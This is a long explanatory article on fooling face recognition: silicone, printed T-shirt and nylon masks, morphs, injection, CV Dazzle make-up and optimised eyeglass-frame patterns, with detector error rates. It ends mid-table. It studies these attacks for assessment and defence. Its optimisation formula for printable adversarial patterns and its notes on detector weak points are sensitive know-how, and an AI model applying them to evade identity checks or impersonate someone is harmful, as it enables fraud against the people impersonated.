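# Adversarial Face Masks and the Spoofing of Police and Government Identity Checks

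## How face recognition works and where it can be fooled

Face recognition software compares images of faces to judge whether they show the same person. Border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs, licensing offices use it to catch people who apply twice under different names, and police forces use it to look for a suspect among photographs of people they have arrested. Spoofing means deliberately deceiving such a check. People have done this with silicone masks that pass for a real face, with passport photographs blended from two people, and with faked video in place of a selfie. An adversarial face mask instead bears a printed pattern computed to make the software err, and it need not resemble anyone.

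Each of these tricks disturbs a particular step in the recognition process, and a defence at one step may do little for the others.

### From a face to a score

*Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) describes a fully automatic face recognition system. A camera records video, and detection software finds and crops the faces in each frame. Alignment software then rotates and scales each crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network turns the aligned crop into a list of numbers called a face embedding, designed so that embeddings of the same person are close together and those of different people are far apart. The system compares the new embedding with stored ones and confirms the best match only if its score passes a threshold.

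The stored faces make up the gallery, and the new image is the probe image. Enrolment adds a person's face to the gallery under an identity.

Developers train the network on large collections of photographs until it produces similar embeddings for pictures of the same person. No single entry in an embedding stands for a feature such as the width of the nose. The trained network also works on people who never appeared in the collection. Each developer's network produces different embeddings. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), part of a series of public evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found stored face data ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes per image, all in proprietary formats. A pattern computed to fool one network may therefore not work on another.

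Research systems commonly measure closeness by cosine similarity. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, give the standard formula, which for two embeddings a and b is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result runs from −1 to 1. If each face had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Real scores for the same person are well below 1. With ArcFace, a widely used research model, Zolfi and colleagues measured an average of 0.73 between people's ordinary photographs and their stored embeddings. When they digitally added a plain blue surgical mask to the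 photographs, the average dropped to 0.40.

Commercial products use their own scoring scales. In British government tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, one company's algorithm had a threshold of 0.8, while another's had thresholds between 3052 and 3981. An outsider can therefore learn very little from a raw score until someone has measured the errors that go with it.

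### Match errors and the size of the gallery

Face recognition has two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it. For a given algorithm, raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

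Good algorithms can keep false matches very rare while rejecting few genuine pairs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a 2026 round of NIST's tests, which by then covered more than 350 algorithms. One newcomer wrongly rejected 1.08 per cent of genuine pairs of border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million, which placed it only 112th.

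Tests measure the false match rate by pairing random strangers, none of whom is trying to look like anyone else. A rate of one in a million therefore does not indicate how often a deliberate impersonation will succeed.

The rate's practical meaning depends on how many comparisons the system makes. Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks a face against the single identity the person claims, as a passport gate does. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares a face with the whole gallery, as police do with an image of a suspect. For verification in online identity checks, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false non-match rate of 1 in 100 or better. The same false match rate would be useless in a search of a large gallery.

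Take a gallery of 10 million people and a probe image of a stranger who is not among them. A gallery of this size is realistic: the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) gives 12 million identities as the size of NIST's largest one-to-many test. Suppose the threshold gives a false match rate of one in a million. The search makes 10 million comparisons, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, so on average it returns ten candidates, every one of them wrong. For the chance that a search returns at least one false candidate, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses the formula 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate and N the number of people in the gallery. This quantity is the false positive identification rate. For 10 million people the formula gives:

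| False match rate | Average number of false candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | practically certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

When online identity services search for duplicate applicants, the US guidelines allow at most one false positive in 1,000 searches. For this gallery, that limit corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where the false match rate is a million times lower than the 1 in 10,000 that the same guidelines accept for a one-to-one check.

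The arithmetic is based on independent comparisons, but real galleries contain twins, siblings and unrelated lookalikes, and some search software does not compare the probe with every entry. Even so, it is well established that a larger gallery makes a strong lookalike near the top of the results more likely. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews several studies with this result.

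### What a higher threshold costs

The threshold rises as you move down the table, and a higher threshold means more missed people. In NIST's 2018 tests on a gallery of 12 million, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in little more than 0.1 per cent of searches when no threshold applied. When NIST allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 searches, the most accurate algorithm missed 7.9 per cent. Those figures are old, and ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) puts the misses of several leading algorithms at 0.10 to 0.15 per cent for the same false alarm rate. It gives no gallery size, however, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

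Poor images can make a face recognition system miss people who are in its gallery. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, shrank police-style portraits until the eyes were about five pixels apart. Using a threshold set on good photographs, the system then recognised fewer than 2 per cent of the people who were in the gallery, even though none of them was in disguise.

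British police faced the same trade-off in 2024. A review for the Home Office had found that searches of the Police National Database were more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, so the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches with a potential match had dropped from 56 to 14 per cent, according to the online magazine DESIblitz, which cites the Guardian. That drop does not show how many of the lost leads were correct.

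### Dodging and impersonation

An attacker may try to avoid being recognised as himself, which is called dodging, or to be recognised as a particular other person, which is called impersonation. A dodger wants the embedding of his face to have a low similarity to his own stored embedding, while an impersonator wants a high similarity to someone else's.

Dodging is usually easier than impersonation, because a dodger can move in any direction away from their own embedding, while an impersonator has to land close to one chosen point. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between strangers and makes impersonation harder, but it also makes dodging easier. A person with the average score of 0.40 that Zolfi and colleagues measured for plain surgical masks still matches at a threshold of 0.3 but goes unrecognised at 0.5, even without a computed pattern on the mask.

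Police investigators often search without a threshold. They ask for a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 closest faces, and an examiner reviews them. However low a dodger's score, he drops off this list only when at least 50 other people score higher. In the gallery of 10 million, his score would have to fall to the level where the false match rate is five in a million. He could evade an automatic alarm set at a false match rate of one in 10 billion with a much higher score.

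NIST points out that a search set to return a fixed number of candidates does so even when the person is not in the gallery, so the false positive rate for such people is 100 per cent. When dodging succeeds, the search also returns a full list of names, all belonging to other people. Whether harm follows depends on the examiner and on what the police do next.

### Three places to attack

Ramachandra and Busch (2017), in *Presentation Attack Detection Methods for Face Recognition Systems*, describe nine points of vulnerability from an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-1. They run from the camera through the software that extracts and compares features to the final decision. Exploiting many of them requires breaking into the computer system. Attacks using masks, patterns, blended photographs and fake selfies have mostly targeted three places.

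One place to attack a face recognition system is the face before the camera. A presentation attack shows the camera something false, such as a mask, a photograph or a screen. Ramachandra and Busch write that these attacks are popular because the props are easy to make and the attacker doesn't need to know how the system works. Attacks that use a computed pattern are more demanding. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's answers, or a different model on which to prepare. Wang and colleagues consider the black-box case more realistic and more difficult. They also note that a physical pattern can alter only the area it covers, whereas someone editing a digital image can change every pixel.

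An attacker can also target the signal between the camera and the comparison software. An injection attack replaces the camera's video with false video, so the attacker doesn't have to present a mask to the camera or worry about bad lighting.

The last point of attack is the stored photograph. If a false image enters the gallery or the passport at enrolment, every later comparison uses the wrong reference. One such image is a morph, a photograph blended from two people's faces so that both can match it. Mask detection can't catch a morph at the border, because the camera there sees a real, undisguised face.

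### Desk, gate, street and phone

At a staffed border desk, an officer sees the traveller up close and can ask them to remove a face covering, so a mask covered in coloured patches would fail before any software ran. The more serious risks are a mask lifelike enough to deceive the officer too, and a blended photograph in a genuine passport. NIST requires a similar human check when US identity services collect biometrics on site. The operator must look for "unexpected non-natural materials" on the face or fingers.

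An unstaffed gate makes the same one-to-one comparison with less human attention. Ramachandra and Busch consider presentation attacks a particular concern at automated border control, and they suggest that cheaper props may work where nobody supervises the camera. The gate has some advantages over other unattended systems because the agency owns the camera, controls the lighting and can add sensors. Blended photographs are still a threat here.

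A street camera searches for people who have made no claim about who they are, so the natural attack is dodging. Thousands of innocent people walk past and few staff are available to review alarms, so the operator has to set a high threshold, which makes dodging easier. Poor images make it easier still. In NIST's 2018 tests on uncontrolled photographs from the press and the internet, the algorithms in one comparison missed 31 to 38 per cent of people at one false alarm per 100 searches, against 0.4 to 2.8 per cent on mugshots. In a retrospective search, by contrast, an examiner can study a single image at length. Police in England and Wales run more than 25,000 of these searches a month against custody photographs, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*.

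In a selfie check on a phone, the attacker holds the camera. The attacker usually aims to open an account or claim a benefit in another person's name, and can use either presentation or injection. According to NIST's guidelines, all types of remote identity check are in some way vulnerable to injection, including video calls with a human agent. Face comparison cannot stop injection, because a good fake matches the victim's photograph. The guidelines therefore require services to look for signs that the video did not come from a genuine camera, and to examine the images for traces of forgery.

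### The error rates of attack detectors

Presentation attack detection (PAD) uses software or sensors to try to distinguish a live, undisguised face from a presentation attack. This is a different task from the matcher's, and PAD has two error rates of its own.

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine faces it rejects as attacks. If a laboratory presents 200 masks and the detector catches 186, the APCER is 14/200, or 7 per cent. If 10,000 honest travellers use a gate and the detector stops 100, the BPCER is 1 per cent. If the detector also caught one attacker that day, 100 of its 101 alarms would be false.

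The share of attacks a detection method accepts (its APCER) is meaningless without the share of genuine faces it rejects, and vice versa. Ramachandra and Busch tested 14 older detection methods on a public set of genuine and fake faces. On low-quality images, one method accepted none of the printed photographs but rejected 94 per cent of the genuine faces. The same method accepted 99 per cent of the attacks that showed a face on a screen.

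That reversal is why the standard calculates APCER separately for each type of attack object. A low rate for printed photographs doesn't show that a system can detect silicone masks, and an average of the two could hide a complete failure on one. An impersonator's fake must both pass the detector and match the victim, so impersonation also has a combined measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate. NIST's guidelines require this rate to stay below 7 per cent for remote checks. The rate doesn't cover dodgers, who have no victim to match, so a system can meet the limit and still be easy to hide from.

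## Lifelike masks of real faces, from silicone to printed nylon

Someone who only wants to avoid being recognized can wear a stock mask of any other face, but an impersonator needs a copy of one particular person's face. Criminals were already using stock masks in 2010, years before researchers measured how well a custom copy fools commercial software.

### The Ohio robberies of 2010

In March and April 2010, Conrad Zdzierak, a white man, robbed four banks, a credit union and a pharmacy in Ohio of about $15,000 while wearing a lifelike mask of a black man's face. Witnesses described a black man, and surveillance video appeared to show one, according to ABC7's *Police fooled by lifelike mask in Ohio robberies*.

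Police first arrested an innocent black man after several callers to a tip line named him, according to WCPO's *Masked bank robbery shows you can't believe what you see*. ABA Journal's *'Hyper-Realistic' Mask Results in Arrest of Wrong Suspect* says that most of the tellers picked him out of a set of photographs, and The Root's *White Robber, Black Mask, and No, It's Not a Fanon Book* says that six of seven eyewitnesses did. His mother also mistook the robber for him, though accounts differ on how. The county prosecutor told WCPO that she met detectives at the door and said she had just seen her son on television robbing a bank. A detective quoted by ABA Journal said that police showed her the picture. The man went free only after Zdzierak's girlfriend contacted the authorities. Zdzierak pleaded guilty to one count of aggravated robbery and five of robbery, according to CBS News' *Police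 Fooled by Lifelike Mask in Ohio Robberies*.

The mask fooled people here, and none of these accounts mentions face recognition software. All six witnesses who agreed had seen the same mask. Their agreement showed that the arrested man looked like the mask, but it didn't help police identify the person wearing it.

A face search could have failed in the same way. If police had compared the surveillance image with a gallery of custody photographs, the software would have listed people who resembled the mask.

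### Why a copied face needs no knowledge of the software

Impersonation requires a closer copy, but the attacker still doesn't need to know how the software works. Training makes a recognition network largely insensitive to changes in lighting, pose and camera. If a mask reproduces the victim's face well enough, the remaining differences have no more effect than a change of lighting, and the mask's embedding is close to the victim's. The same mask should therefore work on any network that recognises the victim well, whereas a computed pattern exploits the errors of a particular model.

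A better matcher may therefore be easier to fool with a copy. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues reviewed earlier tests in *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) and found this pattern. In one test with printed photographs and screens, three modern neural networks accepted between 92.7 and 99.8 per cent of the fakes. An older algorithm accepted only 36.1 per cent, partly because it was poor at recognising faces in general, and at the same threshold it also turned away many genuine users.

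The attacker needs pictures of the victim that are good enough to copy, and he must know that the victim is enrolled in the system. At a passport gate, he also needs the victim's passport.

### Silicone masks against commercial matchers

In the studies of three-dimensional masks that Ibsen and colleagues list from before 2019, older matchers accepted between 65.7 and 97.6 per cent of the masks. But the testers had set the threshold where false matches and false non-matches were equally common, which is looser than an identity check would normally use.

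Researchers took longer to answer the main question about flexible masks, which was whether a face matcher would accept the wearer as a specific person. One study of latex masks used generic faces, so it could test only whether cameras detected the masks. A later study used six custom silicone masks and found three academic networks vulnerable to them. Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues then tested such masks against commercial products in *Custom silicone Face Masks* (2019), which they believed was the first published test of this kind.

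The researchers paid a special-effects company about $4,000 per mask for silicone masks of eight people. They photographed the people and the masks with three smartphones and compared the pictures using software from Neurotechnology and Cognitec. The table gives the share of mask images that each system accepted as the real person at the vendor's threshold for one false match per 1,000 comparisons between strangers.

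| System | iPhone X | Samsung S7 | Samsung S8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology | 10.12% | 12.21% | 28.20% |
| Cognitec | 19.02% | 3.31% | 20.51% |

At a threshold of one false match in 10,000, the loosest that NIST's guidelines allow for online identity checks, neither system accepted any mask images. Both systems also accepted every genuine image at this threshold and at the looser one tested.

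The masks' match scores were surprisingly low for their price. Ramachandra and colleagues plot the Neurotechnology scores, in which the masks overlap heavily with strangers and the genuine pairs are well apart from both. The software therefore scored most of the masks much as it would a different person. Copying a face still helped the attacker, because at the looser threshold the masks got through between 33 and 282 times as often as the setting allows for random strangers.

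The zero at the strict threshold is weaker evidence than it looks. The several hundred mask images all came from eight masks, so one better mask could change the result. The masks were also shown on custom-made stands with artificial eyes, not worn by people. Ramachandra and colleagues call for tests with worn masks and with the gaps around the eyes concealed, but it is hard to guess how the result would change. A wearer supplies real eyes and natural movement, but the mask may fit badly.

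The same team also tested five detectors that look for unnatural texture in the image. Their equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the share of attacks accepted equals the share of genuine faces rejected. Random guessing would give a rate of 50 per cent. The best detector made no errors when the training and test pictures came from the same phone, but its equal error rate rose to between 24.66 and 40.68 per cent when the test pictures came from phones it had not trained on.

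Heat may also reveal a mask. The earlier silicone study used a thermal camera to measure facial heat and reached an equal error rate of 7.5 per cent. Ramachandra and colleagues doubt that this method is robust, because a silicone mask can warm up considerably when worn for a long time.

### Kneron's tests and the two Schiphol stories

In December 2019, Kneron announced that it had fooled face recognition terminals in public places. The company was developing its own face recognition, so it had a commercial reason to publicise other systems' failures. Roberts (2019) reported in the Fortune article *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* that Kneron's team had used high-quality 3D masks to make purchases in Asian shops through the Chinese payment services Alipay and WeChat.

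News reports disagree about what happened at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. Roberts writes that the team used a photograph on a phone screen, not a mask, at a self-boarding terminal. Retail Customer Experience's *Researchers* (2019), which relies on a Business Insider report, reports that a printed mask fooled a passport control gate and that Kneron also fooled a Chinese border checkpoint. *Paper Masks Are Fooling Facial Recognition Software* (Holmes, 2020) also describes a printed mask at an airport. Roberts doesn't mention a border checkpoint, but writes that the team said it had entered Chinese railway stations in the same way as at Schiphol.

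The difference matters because a passport gate is part of border control, while a boarding terminal checks passengers onto a flight. NL Times' *Schiphol again experiments with boarding with facial recognition tech* (2019) describes a trial with Cathay Pacific in which volunteers could board by face recognition, without showing a passport or boarding pass. This makes Roberts's version plausible but doesn't confirm it. A Dutch government document on the official publications site Officiële Bekendmakingen describes passport gates that check for a live person, to stop travellers who use a mask or a printed photograph. The document is not about Kneron and doesn't show how well the gates worked in 2019. Schiphol, WeChat and Alipay did not answer Fortune's questions.

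The safest conclusion is that Kneron fooled some terminal at Schiphol, probably with a picture on a phone. Even this relies on Kneron's own account, and neither Roberts nor Retail Customer Experience reports how many attempts failed. The passport gate claim is too uncertain to count as evidence that a mask can get someone across a border. Security guards had also given permission for the tests, according to Retail Customer Experience, so the tests only measured whether the machines could be fooled. Kneron's researchers acknowledged that a human guard would notice the mask.

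Kneron could not fool Apple's face recognition, and Retail Customer Experience reports that it could not fool Huawei's either. Both systems project a pattern of light onto the face to measure its shape, which makes a flat picture easy to detect. Kneron said its own software also resisted the printed mask, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked this.

Kneron also said it expected mask fraud to remain rare and to threaten mainly rich or famous people, because its masks came from specialist makers in Japan.

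### Faces printed on T-shirts

A printed face is much cheaper than a sculpted one, and the attacker doesn't have to wear it on their head. Border agencies had already identified T-shirts bearing a face as a possible attack when Ibsen and colleagues tested them in 2022. The researchers printed 100 computer-generated faces on 100 shirts. Eight people wore the shirts in eight poses, which produced 1,608 attack images.

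To match a face printed on a shirt, the system has to detect that face and ignore the wearer's. Three face-detection programs found the printed face in more than 99 per cent of images. They also found the real face every time when the wearer stood normally, and a system that detects two faces may refuse to continue or call for an operator. An ordinary face mask hardly helped, since the programs still found the real face in 97 per cent of those images. That rate dropped sharply, to about 8 per cent, only when wearers covered their faces with their hands. A traveller doing that at a gate would look odd to anyone watching, so the attack suits places with little supervision.

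For the matching test, Ibsen and colleagues assumed that the system had picked the printed face. They tested the research model ArcFace and an unnamed commercial product, with a threshold of one false match in 1,000. When the stored photograph was the same picture as the one on the shirt, as it might be with a stolen passport, ArcFace accepted 98.9 per cent of the shirts and the commercial product accepted 99.6 per cent. When the stored photographs were other pictures of the same face, the rates were 92.7 and 96.7 per cent. These pictures were edited versions of one computer-generated face, so they may vary less than real photographs taken years apart.

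At the same nominal threshold, the $4,000 silicone masks had reached 28 per cent at best. The experiments used different software and different faces, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it makes sense that printed masks would score higher. A sculptor has to rebuild the victim's face by hand, and small errors of shape or colour add up. A printer reproduces the photograph itself, and the matcher compares photographs. A printed mask can therefore score higher than a silicone one even when only the silicone one would fool a bank teller.

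Two existing detectors, trained on ten other kinds of attack, performed poorly on the shirts at first, with equal error rates of about 24 to 26 per cent. A new method that combined depth measurements with a search for unusual images reduced this to 12.5 per cent. To catch 95 per cent of the shirts, however, it had to reject 18.5 per cent of genuine faces, which would be too many for a busy border gate.

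All of these detectors examined only the cropped face. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) instead used the whole picture to check whether the face was in the right place. Their program detects the person and the face separately, then measures the distance between the top of the body and the top of the face, which is large when the face is on someone's chest. On the same shirts and 152 genuine images of 19 people, this simple rule separated every attack from every genuine image.

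The rule relies on only one person being in view, which is a reasonable assumption inside a closed border gate but not in a street. It also checks for just one kind of mistake. According to the 2026 study, other detectors would be needed if the attacker held the printed face in front of his own.

### Nylon masks

A printed nylon mask carries a photograph of a face on fabric that stretches over the wearer's head, so the print takes on some of the depth of a real face. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues believe their 2025 paper, *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, was the first to study these masks as an attack on face recognition. They bought 28 masks from an online seller, 26 with men's faces and two with women's. Twenty-five people wore the masks over the face and on the back of the head, and the researchers also put them on mannequins in both positions.

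They filmed everything in short clips on an iPhone 11 Pro over three months and took five frames from each clip. This gave 51,218 attack images, which the paper's abstract misprints as 51,281. Of these, 11,627 show a mask worn over a person's face and 20,794 a mask on the back of a person's head. Another 9,375 show the mannequins from the front and 9,422 from the back. For comparison, 100 people recorded ordinary selfie videos, which yielded 3,760 genuine images.

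The team then tested five existing detectors on the collection. None had been trained on nylon masks. Each detector had four versions, each trained on a different three of four public collections of genuine and fake faces. The table gives each detector's average equal error rate across its four versions, using the study's abbreviations for the detectors.

| Detector | Worn over the face | Worn on the back of the head | Mannequin, front | Mannequin, back |
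|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% | 6.28% | 6.66% | 6.23% |
| DGUA | 3.39% | 4.43% | 4.15% | 3.39% |
| FLIP | 9.07% | 5.89% | 15.67% | 14.87% |
| LMFD | 12.57% | 9.19% | 12.51% | 11.12% |
| GACD | 17.41% | 28.40% | 20.00% | 20.18% |

The two best detectors did well on an attack they had not been trained on. Manasa and colleagues think that blurring, distortion and a loss of fine detail make the stretched print detectable. Three of the five detectors had lower error rates on masks worn over the face than on masks worn on the back of the head, where hair and an uneven surface make the images more varied.

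GACD, the weakest detector, was also the least predictable. Its error on masks worn over the face had a standard deviation of 20.82 percentage points, larger than its average error, so its accuracy depended heavily on which collections it was trained on. On mannequins seen from the front, even CF went from rejecting 4.82 per cent of genuine faces when set to let 10 per cent of masks through to rejecting an average of 29.49 per cent when set to let 5 per cent through. The higher figure again varied enormously between versions.

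The study measured whether detectors spot a nylon mask. It did not test any face matchers, so no one yet knows how often recognition software would accept the wearer as the person in the print. The T-shirt results suggest that a printed face can match very well, but a shirt hangs fairly flat, and nylon pulled over someone else's nose and cheekbones may distort the victim's features.

The detector results do allow a worst-case estimate, which assumes that every nylon mask matches its victim perfectly, so the share of impostors accepted equals the share of masks the detector misses. When CF was set to miss 5 per cent of masks worn over the face, which would keep a service under NIST's 7 per cent limit for accepted impostors, it rejected only 1.94 per cent of genuine users. At the same miss rate, GACD would reject about one in three.

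This would be harder in a real service than the arithmetic implies, because the 5 per cent setting comes from the nylon images themselves, and an operator who has never seen such a mask can't know which setting to choose. The evidence is also weaker than the size of the collection suggests, since all 51,218 images come from 28 masks, and frames from a two-second clip are nearly identical. The genuine participants were all Asian, whereas the masks also showed white and African faces, so the rejection rates may not hold for other users.

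NTNU, the Norwegian university where Ramachandra is a professor, brought the subject to the press in autumn 2026. Forskning.no's *Ansiktsmasker kan true din digitale sikkerhet* (2026), which NTNU wrote and paid for, quotes Ramachandra warning that many recognition systems will struggle. In Johnsen's *Svindlere kopierer ansiktet ditt* (2026), an NTNU professor calls the contest between detectors and attackers a game of cat and mouse. In Poland, Benchmark.pl's *Kominiarki wracają. Mogą oszukać systemy biometryczne* (2026) drew on NTNU's material to report that printed nylon masks can mislead advanced biometric systems.

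The 2025 experiment partly supports that statement for detectors, because some of the five missed many masks and others missed few. It provides no evidence either way about recognition. NTNU's point about access is better supported. Benchmark.pl reports the researchers' view that nylon masks are cheaper and easier to get than silicone ones, and the team bought all 28 online. Kneron had expected mask fraud to stay rare because good masks came from a few specialists, but that reason no longer holds if printed masks are good enough.

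## From dazzle make-up to computed eyeglass frames, 2010 to 2019

A lifelike mask can fool both people and software. In 2010 Adam Harvey, an artist then studying at New York University, tried to design make-up and hairstyles that would hide a face from a computer, though any passer-by would notice them. Within a decade, researchers were using computers to generate the designs and printing them on eyeglass frames and stickers.

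### Hiding from the detectors of 2010

Harvey named *CV Dazzle* after the dazzle paint of the First World War, which made a battleship's size and direction hard to judge. His target was the Viola–Jones detector, a free and widely used program for finding faces in pictures.

The detector moves a window across a greyscale image and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. In most faces, for example, the eye sockets are darker than the bridge of the nose. Each comparison adds one of two fixed amounts to a total, and the window passes a stage if the total exceeds that stage's threshold. There are 20 to 25 stages, and the detector drops a window as soon as it fails one. This saves time on blank walls, but a disguise only has to make a face fail one stage.

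Harvey used a search program to generate the images that the detector scored as most face-like. These images showed that the detector relied heavily on dark eyes, symmetry, a steady nose bridge and the shadow under the nose. His looks swapped some of the light and dark areas. He tested five looks against four ready-made versions of the detector, and they prevented detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. Only his first look failed, against the version for faces in profile. All the tests used still photographs with the pose and lighting of a passport picture, and Harvey warns that light from another direction would move the shadows and change the outcome.

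Harvey offered protection from "face detection, tracking and recognition" on his 2010 thesis page, but he later stressed that the original looks targeted only detection. They stopped recognition only when it depended on the detector they defeated, so an investigator could still have marked the face by hand and searched for it.

The first five looks are now obsolete. Harvey thinks security systems dropped Viola–Jones between 2013 and 2016, and since 2016 he has advised against using those looks. Neural networks that learn their own visual features replaced it. Viola–Jones also learned from examples, but only from small greyscale pictures, and it could combine only simple patches of light and dark. Developers everywhere had used the same few public versions of it, so a look that worked against one system worked against many. Harvey designed two new looks for neural networks in 2020, but he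 gives no test results for them in his account.

Harvey's other project, *HyperFace*, put the camouflage around the face instead of on it. It was a fabric covered in false faces, each designed to score higher with the detector than a real one. A system that keeps only the highest-scoring face in the picture would then pick a decoy, but one that processes every face would still process the wearer's. The pattern appeared as a textile print in January 2017, when Viola–Jones was already falling out of use. Harvey never sold it because he considered its value temporary.

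Computed changes to an image could also hide a face from a detector, with less alteration than Harvey's make-up. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, calculated changes to 20 photographs that would make the Viola–Jones detector miss the face. They succeeded with 19, though the changes were often easy to see. When they added accessories to the pictures before calculating the changes, they succeeded with all 20, and the average change to a pixel fell from 16.06 to 3.01 units. They tested these changes only in image files. In the main part of their study, they attacked face recognition rather than detection, using a weakness of neural networks that researchers had found three years earlier.

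### Small changes that add up

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. They looked for the smallest change r that would turn the network's answer into a chosen wrong one, by minimising:

|f(x + r) − h| + κ|r|

Here x is the original picture, r is the change made to it, f(x + r) is the network's output for the changed picture, and h is the output that would represent complete certainty in the wrong answer. κ sets the weight given to the size of the change.

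Szegedy and colleagues suspected that these attacks work because networks have rare blind spots that training pictures never cover. Later researchers, as Sharif and colleagues recount, found a simpler explanation in how each unit of a network adds up its inputs. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 pixel values after multiplying each by either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows these weights raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other pixel by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the total, but because they all push it the same way, together they add 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.01, a hundredth as much.

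A real network has many layers of such units, but anyone with a copy of it can calculate how a change to each pixel would change the output. Developers need the same calculation to train the network.

This gives an attacker complete control over a digital photograph. Sharif and colleagues used a computer to alter whole faces and succeeded in every attempt at both dodging and impersonation, with an average change of 1.7 units per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, so such a subtle change would be lost in print. An attacker also can't alter a living face pixel by pixel.

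Their solution was to make large changes to a small area. Eyeglass frames covered about 6.5 per cent of the image, and the computer could give them any colours. In digital tests, dodging still succeeded every time. Impersonation succeeded every time against two networks and in 91.67 per cent of attempts against a third, which recognised 2,622 celebrities.

### What a wearable pattern has to satisfy

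A pattern for the real world has to survive movement, a printer and a camera. For a system that compares embeddings, a dodger's computer looks for the pattern p that makes this total as small as possible:

average of cos(f(x with p), e) + α · TV(p) + β · NPS(p)

The first term is the cosine similarity between the wearer's stored embedding e and the embedding of a photograph x containing the pattern. For impersonation, e is the target's embedding and the term gets a minus sign, so that a smaller total means a higher similarity. The 2016 study used the same logic with the probabilities its networks assigned to each person, rather than cosine similarity.

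The average covers many pictures of the wearer, with different head angles and slightly different positions of the pattern. Later versions also varied the lighting. Without this averaging, the computer would find a pattern that worked for one photograph but failed when the wearer moved.

TV is total variation, the smoothness penalty. For a pattern whose pixel in row i and column j has the value p(i, j), it is:

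TV(p) = Σ √[(p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²]

Total variation adds up the differences in value between neighbouring pixels. In a single row, the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give a total of 0.3, while 0, 1, 0 and 1 give 3. Cameras blur sharp changes, so an attack that depends on them tends to fail. Smooth patches of colour also look more like an ordinary object.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up these products across all the pixels. If a printer could make only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.2 would score 0 × 0.6 = 0, and a pixel of 1.0 would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

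The numbers α and β weight the two penalties. Each restriction leaves fewer patterns to choose from, so a printable pattern usually fools the network less thoroughly than the best digital one.

### An example with two numbers

In a simplified example, a network's embeddings have only two entries and the system's threshold is 0.38. A woman's stored embedding is (1, 0), and a new photograph of her has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80. This is above the threshold, so the system recognises her.

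She then puts on a pair of patterned glasses that move her embedding to (0.30, 0.95). The length of this list is √(0.09 + 0.9025), or about 0.996. Her score is 0.30/0.996, or about 0.30, so the system no longer recognises her.

The same glasses could be useless for impersonation. If she wanted to pass as someone whose embedding is (0.6, −0.8), her face would score 0 without the glasses and about −0.58 with them. The glasses also moved her embedding towards (0, 1), so she would score about 0.95 against anyone stored near that point and be falsely matched to them. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, which leaves much more room to move away from one's own embedding without landing near a stranger's.

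Suppose the printer dulls the colours and the camera records her at (0.45, 0.89). Her score rises to 0.45, above the threshold, and the attack fails. Averaging can hide such failures. Three photographs with scores of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50 average 0.32, but a system that checks all three would recognise her in the last one.

### The eyeglass frames of 2016

Sharif and colleagues ran physical tests in which three of them wore the glasses. They adapted an existing network into two versions, one that recognised ten people and one that recognised 143, and both included the three wearers. They had full access to both networks. For each network, each wearer tried once to avoid recognition and once to impersonate a randomly chosen person. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced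 30 to 50 images.

The table gives the share of images in which each attempt succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence passed a threshold at which it still accepted about 92 per cent of genuine images.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
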